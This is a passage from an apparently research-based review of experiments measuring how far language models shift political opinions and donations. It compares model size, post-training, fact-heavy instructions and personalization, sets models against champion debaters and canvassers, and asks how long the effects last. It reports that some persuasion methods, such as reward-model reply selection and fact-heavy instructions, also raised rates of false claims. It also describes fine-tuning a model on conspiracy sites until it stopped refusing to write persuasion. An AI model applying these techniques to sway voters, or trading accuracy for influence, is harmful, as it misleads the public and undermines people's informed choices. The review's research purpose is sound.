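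| What the researchers compared | Added effect in points (95% interval) | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, all models | +1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 10.6 for the leading models |
| Ten times the training computation, identical post-training | +1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) | – |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 | About 8.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, Llama models | +2.32 | 7.3 |
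| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | +0.63 | 9.8 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.26, not significant | – |
| Instruction to use facts against "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 8.3 |
| Personalization | +0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | 8.5 |
| Conversation against a 200-word message, GPT-4o | +2.94 | 6.1 |
| Conversation against a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | +3.60 | 6.9 |

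### Post-training against size

In these studies, size means the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Among the open models that the researchers post-trained identically, the persuasive effect rose from 1.2 points for the smallest Qwen model to 8.7 for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that size may increase persuasion more in conversations than in single messages, but the measured gains provide little evidence of this. If the amount of text stays the same, ten times the parameters means ten times the computation, which added 1.8 points in this experiment and 2.9 in the PNAS experiment. The two experiments used different people, issues and models, so this comparison is rough.

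Among models that their developers had post-trained, size hardly predicted persuasiveness. The estimated gain from ten times the computation was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although those two models are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points that the researchers' curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

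Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between the two GPT-4o versions to post-training. OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed, so they have to assume that both versions had the same initial training. A comparison in the supplementary tables does not require this assumption. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model moved opinion by 6.3 points with the researchers' own post-training and by 8.7 points with its developer's.

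The researchers also tried two kinds of training aimed at persuasion itself. The simpler one trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, which made no clear difference. For the other, they trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect, so the method selects from what a model can already write. It improved persuasion much less for commercial models than for Llama models, perhaps because the commercial models' replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

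With the reward model, the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the GPT-4o of August 2024. The researchers warn that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. Their own system needed more computing power than the Llama model's size suggests, because it also used a specially trained GPT-4o to judge a dozen replies at every turn. The result does not show whether a small reward model would work as well.

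### Instructions and personal data

The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It raised the average effect to 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points achieved by simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The next-best instructions added 1.4 points. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing, which have both worked for human canvassers, did worse than the simple instruction. These techniques may suit people better than machines, since listeners may not believe that a chatbot sympathizes with them.

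To explain why the factual approach worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. Instructions that led to more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points of opinion change (0.23 to 0.38). Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

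Because the instructions were randomly assigned, they must have caused the difference in persuasion. It is less certain that the facts in the replies caused it, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from other features of the reply. A reply with ten facts is usually longer than one with two, and it may also seem more expert. Participants' reports of how much they had learned followed the same pattern as the number of claims. This fits the researchers' explanation that the facts persuaded people, but participants might also report learning more from a reply because it seemed expert.

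Personalization had the smallest reliable effect, at 0.43 points, and none of the three methods added more than 1 point. In the simplest method, the model received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. The other two used this information and nine other items, such as age, party and trust in AI, in post-training or in the reward model. This is more detailed information than GPT-4 had in the PNAS experiment on tailored messages. But a model without it could still ask people why they held their views, so the estimate measures only what the information adds to an ordinary conversation. The small effect is also consistent with the earlier null results, because neither PNAS experiment on tailoring could have reliably detected an effect of this size.

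### Why conversation beat the single message

A 200-word message from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with it added 2.94 points. The researchers report this as a 41% improvement, but it is 48% by their figures. For GPT-4.5 the improvement was 52%. The researchers contrast these results with Argyle and colleagues' finding that six turns of conversation with GPT-4 were no more persuasive than one message.

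Sample size may partly explain why Argyle and colleagues did not detect a gap between conversation and messages. With about 300 people in each condition, they could have detected a gap of 3 points. But their messages had smaller effects, perhaps because they always opposed people's existing views, on two of the most divisive issues in American politics. If conversation is 50% more persuasive than a message, the gap in their study would have been between 1.2 and 2 points, which they could have missed.

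The conversations also differed. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, and it made much the same core arguments in conversations as in messages. Their participants spent a few minutes at most on the exchange, compared with an average of nine in Britain. The British studies used newer models, some of which were told to supply as many facts as possible. The number of turns was similar, so it probably matters less than what the model said in them. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but Argyle and colleagues cautioned that longer conversations might give different results.

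It is also unclear how much the exchange itself contributed in the British studies. Someone who chats for seven turns may read several times as much text as someone shown a 200-word message, and probably sees more facts. Comparing a conversation with a written message of the same length and content would show whether answering people's objections adds anything. Conversation's advantage may also be temporary, since a follow-up a month later found the two formats about equally effective.

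### More claims, and more false ones

The *Science* team had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted the 81% that scored above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated well (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers. The sampled messages all came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, so nobody checked the ratings this way for the models that made the most claims.

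Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts, GPT-4o of March 2025 | More persuasive | 62%, against 78% with other instructions |
| Instruction to use facts, GPT-4.5 (third study) | More persuasive | 72%, against 82% with other instructions |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | 12.5 percentage points fewer |
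| Reward model, Llama models | +2.32 points | 2.2 percentage points fewer |

The percentages don't show how many claims the model made. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the factual instructions, compared with fewer than 10 with other instructions. Participants given the factual version therefore received roughly twice as many accurate claims and at least four times as many inaccurate ones.

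To estimate the maximum combined effect of the methods, the researchers used a machine learning model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training, instructions and personal data should have worked best. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 additional points.

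More persuasive models were not always less accurate. Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making the Llama models less persuasive. Accuracy fell as persuasion rose mainly when a change led a model to make more claims. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that this may happen because a model that has to keep supplying facts runs out of reliable ones.

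If that is right, the false claims are a by-product and do not themselves make the model more persuasive. In a direct test, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary factual instructions, and the estimate was 0.7 points lower (P = 0.16). But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test barely varied inaccuracy. A comparison across all the conditions provides better evidence. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive.

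### Training stages tested separately

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* examined post-training one step at a time. The researchers began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive texts, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it on a collection of persuasive arguments. In the last stage, preference optimization, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had changed more minds. The 835 participants read texts on ten issues from one of these three versions or from GPT-4, or else read a neutral text.

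Training on persuasive arguments increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained version. Preference optimization added only 0.03. The 0.30 gain seems to conflict with the *Science* article, where imitating persuasive conversations had no clear effect, but that study began with competent chat models. Here the comparison was with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so some of the gain may have come from reversing the effects of that training.

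With about 167 people per condition, each of these estimates has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit from preference optimization. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than the neutral text did, which is puzzling because its single messages were clearly persuasive in both PNAS experiments that compared them with a control group. Until this discrepancy is explained, the study is weak evidence about how persuasive any of the models it tested would be elsewhere.

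### What newer models have changed

Most of these results describe models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were leading models in the spring of 2024, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were a year later. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons included no newer models, and that better reasoning in newer models might or might not make them more persuasive. The rates of inaccurate claims also come from the older models and may not hold for current ones.

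The prediction about single messages held for at least another year. 200-word texts from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved British opinion by 6.1 and 6.9 points, not much more than the average model's 5.8 points in the American experiment. The issues and audiences differed, but there is no sign of a sudden improvement.

Results from newer models contradict the broader impression that AI persuasion had levelled off near human ability. In the PNAS experiment, no model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages, but that experiment tested a single short text without a reply. Its result was a poor guide to conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave the factual instructions to models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found them more persuasive than champion debaters.

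## Language models compared with human persuaders

Champion debaters are much stronger persuaders than those researchers usually compare with a language model in these experiments, such as another survey participant, a short written message or a finished campaign advertisement. The result depends considerably on which comparison they choose and on how much each side can say.

### Seven early comparisons

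By May 2025, enough experiments had compared models with people for a first attempt at pooling the results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, published that December, covers 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. It reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between AI and human persuasion divided by the standard deviation of participants' answers. The average *g* was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, that is a difference of half a point, with an interval from about −1.25 to 2.25 points.

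Results varied across the 12 comparisons by more than chance would explain. The researchers attribute about 76% of this variation to real differences between the comparisons. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true *g* in another similar comparison could be anywhere between about −0.2 and +0.25. Models were probably more persuasive than humans in some settings and less persuasive in others.

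The researchers tested whether the choice of model, the format and the subject explained the variation between studies. None of these had a significant effect when tested alone. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation, but the researchers estimated five effects from 12 results and warn of overfitting. By one of those estimates, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuaded people better than GPT-4. The researchers also count five conversational comparisons when they describe the data but only four when they analyse the format.

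The analysis that averaged these 12 comparisons did not record who the human persuaders were or what they stood to gain. They ranged from Prolific users paid about $3 to debate to professional propagandists. Nearly half of the participants came from a single project, which compared a Claude chatbot with campaign advertisements. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average is therefore weak evidence about current models or skilled human opponents.

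### Paid persuaders and quiz answers

In one of the seven studies, an online quiz from 2025, the human persuaders had a financial incentive to succeed. Quiz takers answered ten questions for a reward while chatting live with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This partner sometimes argued for the right answer and sometimes for a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of questions that quiz takers answered correctly.

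| | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for correct answers, and lowered it more when arguing for incorrect ones.

A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, gave a less clear result. The researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment instead of recruiting new ones, using the two types of question that appeared in both experiments. People took DeepSeek's advice 62.6% of the time and the humans' advice 59.3% of the time (P = 0.07). DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive only when it argued for wrong answers, which people accepted 34.7% of the time from DeepSeek and 28.2% of the time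 from humans. For right answers the figures were 92% and 90%, which left little room for a difference.

Claude's advantage also faded during the quiz. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about 1 point with each question, which would leave it 4 points ahead at the tenth. Most of the decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of a correct answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They did not become less likely to follow human persuaders after the same experience. In a single conversation about immigration or the monarchy, people have much less chance of noticing that the persuader is wrong, so the opinion experiments may not detect this kind of learning.

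Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. It also used more words that express certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of these words were more persuasive. But DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude and was less persuasive, so a confident style cannot fully explain Claude's persuasiveness.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

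Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le of Yale had worked on the campaign advertisement project, which found no significant difference between the chatbot and the advertisements. They repeated the comparison with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, some participants chatted with one of four models, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate making the same case, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video.

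The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5 (P < 0.001). All four models had a larger estimated effect than the video, from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. These effects are changes in the share of people who supported the policy, so they are not comparable with the effects in the British conversation experiments.

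The planned comparison on a second issue failed because a technical fault replaced the video against a $15 minimum wage with a blank page. The researchers moved the people who saw the blank page into the placebo group. For the human side of the comparison, they used an estimate of 9.7 points from their earlier project and reweighted it to match the new sample. This lowered the estimate to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The drop is surprisingly large, since the two samples differed only slightly in the characteristics the researchers used. The adjustment also halved the standard error, which reweighting usually increases. With the unadjusted 9.7, the chatbots' lead is 3.9 points (rough interval 0.5 to 7.3).

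A second experiment that November added GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had no human persuaders. The research covers seven models and 19,145 people in total, but only four of the models were tested in the same experiment as human persuaders, and on only one issue.

Even the comparison with video advertisements varies the format as well as the persuader. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words, whereas someone speaking at an ordinary pace says about 75 to 150 in a video of that length. A campaign choosing between a chatbot and an advertisement can use the result as it stands, but it doesn't show that the models argue better than people, because a person who chatted for seven turns might also have beaten the video.

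The Yale researchers also gave half the chatbots the factual instructions that had worked best in the British experiments, and told the other half only to persuade. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

| Model | Instruction to persuade only | Factual instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
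| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, first experiment | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4, second experiment | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The loss for GPT is better established than the gains for Claude and Grok. It appears in both experiments, and the 4.4-point drop for GPT-4.1 is about 2.7 standard errors. In the first experiment, Claude and Grok each gained less than 1 point, a difference that chance could easily explain.

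To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Without the factual instructions, GPT-5 urged people to act unusually often, for example by calling their state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of this advice, but not in those with more sources and numbers. It is unclear whether the advice caused the larger changes, since a chatbot may suggest a phone call only after the other person has started to agree.

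### Tournament winners and champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Hackenburg and colleagues released in June 2026 and revised in November, compares models with the strongest human persuaders so far. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated one of ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, then chatted with a person or a model for about 14 minutes and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The six persuading models, from four companies, all received the factual instructions. If the Yale result is right, these instructions may have made the two OpenAI models less persuasive.

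For a baseline, the researchers recruited 132 ordinary Prolific users as persuaders. They found better ones through a three-week tournament before the main experiment. Over four rounds, 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations with a separate group of listeners, and the persuaders with the largest estimated effects advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. They earned twice the baseline group's hourly rate, could win up to £1,000, and received a bonus for each conversation based on how their effect compared with the AI's.

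The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. They voted on which policy positions everyone in the experiment, including the AI, would argue for. They also had three weeks' notice, spent about eight paid hours on research and held about five practice conversations each.

The table includes two groups from later experiments, debaters who had received coaching and professional canvassers. Effects are in points of the opinion scale.

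| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The choice of human opponent could therefore halve the AI's lead. The AI was nearly three times as persuasive as ordinary Prolific users, who were the only human persuaders in most of the earlier conversational experiments, but about 1.6 times as persuasive as the elite debaters.

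The tournament winners did 2.5 points better than the ordinary users, but they were also paid more and received practice and notice, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from talent. The debaters were only about 1 point ahead of the tournament winners, and chance could easily explain that gap. Perhaps persuading a judge who scores arguments is a different skill from changing the mind of a stranger who may not like arguing.

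The AI's average effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points, while the highest estimate for any individual person was 9.9. The statistical model may slightly underestimate the best human persuaders, because it pulls each person's estimate towards the average of their group. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 individual estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but about 16 would be expected by chance if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

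The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger with listeners who began with low agreement (8.7 points) than with those who began with high agreement (3.7 points), whose agreement had less room to rise. Its lead was also slightly smaller with listeners who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, down from 7.0).

### Coaching and canvassing experience

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, read the AI's instructions and see how much each of their earlier listeners' views had changed. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old conversation.

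After the coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The table makes the coaching look less useful than it was, because the 4.6 and the 4.1 use different averages for the AI. When each group of debaters is compared with the AI's result from its own experiment, the gap narrows from 6.0 points to 4.1. About half of that change came from the debaters improving, and the rest from the AI doing slightly worse the second time.

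The canvassers in the third experiment came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare, but they did no better than the tournament winners. Unlike the debaters, they had no paid preparation time or practice on the platform, and their skill at face-to-face persuasion may not transfer well to text chat.

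### Speed and length

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote an average of 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a slower, briefer AI to the second experiment, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models obeyed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new limit each day to bring the average back on course:

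next target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × AI's average so far) / (1 − share of sample collected)

If the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI had averaged 61 by the halfway point, the next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words.

With these limits, the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). This interval excludes differences much larger than 1.5 points in either direction, whereas many of the null results on personalization are compatible with sizeable effects. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one.

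The researchers think information explains the difference. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and listeners rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less. They also rated it as less enjoyable and understanding, but those ratings fell only about half as much. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

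I would put more weight on the amount of text than on the number of facts, though.

Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but only matched their persuasiveness. In the Yale experiments, too, conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive. Neither project varied the number of facts while keeping the length constant. The restricted condition also did not separate the effect of length from that of speed, and a wait of a minute and a half may itself make a conversation less engaging.

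### Short replies in the 2025 debates

In the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the stages had fixed times, so it gained nothing by writing quickly. These limits were unintentionally much the same as those in the restricted condition, which produced the tie. They may explain why GPT-4 had no clear advantage over human debaters when it had no personal information about its opponents.

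This is an inference, because the two experiments also differed in many other ways. The 2025 participants had to argue a side, while the British listeners only had to respond. The models were also more than two years apart. The human opponents were weaker in 2025. Even the restricted AI did about 5 points better than ordinary Prolific users, if results from separate experiments are comparable, so GPT-4 might have been expected to beat ordinary users even with brief replies, and the 2025 estimates do lean that way. Rerunning the debates with the length limit lifted for a random half of GPT-4's replies would test the explanation directly.

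Equal length may also help to explain the result of the meta-analysis. Seven of its 12 comparisons used single written messages, in which a model cannot say several times as much as a person. In the PNAS experiment on model size, no model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages, which were of similar length. The quiz fits this explanation less well, because DeepSeek wrote more than three times as much as the human persuaders and had no clear overall advantage.

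### Real donations

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to Save the Children. Each listener received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation of about ten minutes, could give any part of it to the charity. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, instructed to explain what a donation achieves.

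Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence (interval 6.4 to 15.1). The AI persuaded 6 more people in every 100 to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

The abstract describes the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers (17.2 divided by 6.4). That ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0.0 to 12.8. If their true effect was close to zero, the ratio could be very large, and if it was near 12.8, the AI might have been less than twice as effective.

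Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the researchers overstate this result, since decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary giving. The canvassers' record supports this objection, because they had raised an average of £36.50 per donor from people giving away their own money, not a bonus received minutes earlier. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect on donations.

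Listeners rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including six that its instructions did not mention. The AI may have used all of them, or listeners who enjoyed the conversation may have rated it highly on everything.

### Typing to paid strangers

All the human experts had to type, and the platform made this harder than usual by not letting them paste text or start writing while they waited for a reply. The researchers had to block pasting to keep out AI-written messages, but campaign workers who text voters can normally use prepared answers.

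In a spoken conversation, the AI should lose most of its advantage in volume. A debater took 95 seconds to type 54 words, but someone talking at an ordinary pace would say about 240 in that time, close to the AI's 294. A listener also can't take in speech from an AI much faster than speech from a person. If volume explains the AI's lead, the lead should shrink as well. The researchers are cautious about expecting people to gain much from rapport, because recent studies found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text and that skilled, non-judgmental listening added nothing.

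The listeners earned about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to read replies of nearly 300 words. They could end the conversation after the second turn, but in the first two experiments fewer people dropped out with the AI than with human persuaders, despite the long replies. An unpaid voter could delete a message of that length. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes this distinction between winning a debate and getting people to listen.

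The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners. A friend, a family doctor or a local councillor may need far fewer words to persuade someone, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

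## From survey effects to influence in the real world

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses a two-step account of political persuasion, in which voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Survey experiments measure acceptance among people who are almost certain to receive the message. To change an election, the effect must also last until polling day, withstand opposing messages, and turn into votes.

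### Who would have the conversation

People seem willing to continue a political conversation with a chatbot. In the British experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*, participants stayed for an average of seven turns, although they could have stopped after two for the same fee. But they had already come to a research website to earn money, so the result is a poor guide to how many voters would answer an unexpected text from a campaign's chatbot. The researchers call this a critical bottleneck. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, has the same reservation.

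Exposure also accounts for much of the cost. A model can write an argument for almost nothing, but *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates from simulations that, including the cost of reaching voters, persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional campaigning. The paper concludes that chatbots probably did not pose a substantial threat to democratic societies in 2025, because it was hard to get enough people to talk to them, but that the risk would grow as more people used them.

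In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 21% of US adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. Some who planned to may not have done so. Those who did probably asked a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which a campaign can't instruct to favour its candidate. The companies that build these assistants can reach this audience much more easily than a campaign can.

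### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

The best evidence on real candidates comes from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* on the same day as the *Science* study. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants first named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained their views, and the chatbot used these answers in a three-round conversation of about eight minutes. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump) before and after the conversation, and also said both times how they would vote if the election were that day. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025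 elections in Canada and Poland.

The table compares people who talked to the two opposing chatbots. The gap in preference is in points on the 100-point scale, with 95% intervals, and the gap in stated votes is in people per 100. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots with the standard instructions.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference | Gap in stated votes |
|---|---|---|---|
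| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These gaps overstate what one campaign would gain, because they combine the effects of two opposing chatbots. The candidate experiments had no group that discussed a neutral topic, so the change in voting intentions from before to after the conversation is a closer guide to one chatbot's effect. In the United States, the share of people intending to vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. In Canada, it rose by 5.0 points for Mark Carney and, with the standard instructions, by 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre.

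Most of the change in preference came from people who had favoured the other candidate. According to Waldron, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points when it discussed policy, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points, which Rand called "shockingly large". Rand told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than that of a campaign advertisement.

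In the Canadian and Polish experiments, the researchers also told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, which shrank the gap in preference by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. Without personalization, the gap in Poland was only 1.6 points smaller than in the standard version, with an interval from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger. This fits the earlier experiments in which personal information added little, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit.

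### What remains after a month, and after ten

How long an effect lasts matters a great deal if the conversation takes place in the summer or is meant to change someone's beliefs for good, but less if it takes place the day before the election.

| Experiment | Delay | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* study, conversations with GPT-4o | 1 month | – | – | 36% to 42% |
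| Lin and colleagues, US preference | Over 1 month | 2.9 points | Not significant | About 26% |
| Persuasion contest, AI | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Persuasion contest, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The two percentages from the *Science* study come from separate sets of conversations in its first experiment. The "persuasion contest" compared AI with champion debaters and other skilled people. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the contest's listeners for their opinions again, and 2,782 of about 4,050 replied, most of them ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though it was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the human persuaders.

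If the effect kept fading at the rate that leaves 40% after one month, almost nothing would remain after ten. The 14% that remained therefore suggests that most of an effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts. However, this comparison mixes different models and samples, and the interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from about 3% to 26%. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that an effect still visible after months is unlikely to come from participants merely saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

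Most readers will have seen a higher figure for the American election than 26%. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the two studies, report that roughly a third of the effect persisted. That figure comes from the preregistered analysis, in which Lin and colleagues looked at whether the people whose preference had changed most during the conversation were also furthest from their starting point a month later, and estimated that 34% of the change remained. The estimate would be 25% if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original opinion.

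This method can show persistence where there is none. Suppose somebody's real preference is 60 throughout, but they carelessly mark 55 before the conversation, then 60 both just afterwards and a month later. They appear to have moved by 5 points and kept the whole change. Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first answer, but this hardly helps. If nobody's opinion ever changed and the three answers differed only by small random errors, the method would still estimate that about half the apparent change had persisted. The simulations they ran to support the method include no such errors in the first two answers.

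Comparing the randomly assigned groups a month later avoids the problem, and this comparison gives 26%. The researchers prefer their own method because the direct comparison has much less statistical power, and its results are indeed noisy. The gap in stated votes for Harris was 3.0 percentage points at follow-up, almost as large as at the start, while the gap for Trump was zero. The American data are consistent with a quarter or a third of the effect lasting a month, but they do not establish either figure, and the *Science* study is better evidence that some of it lasts.

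OpenAI tried earlier to measure whether persuasion lasts, using the voice version of GPT-4o. Among over 3,800 people from US states without a close Senate race, conversations with the model changed party preferences 65% as much as conversations with a person did. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations was 0.8%, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

### What the other side says

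In the experiments, a chatbot argues for one side and no opposing campaign responds. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside the experiments, voters also encounter many opposing messages and can avoid or ignore sources they dislike. If two opposing campaigns ran equally good chatbots and reached the same number of voters, their effects would largely cancel out. If one campaign reached more voters, it would have the advantage.

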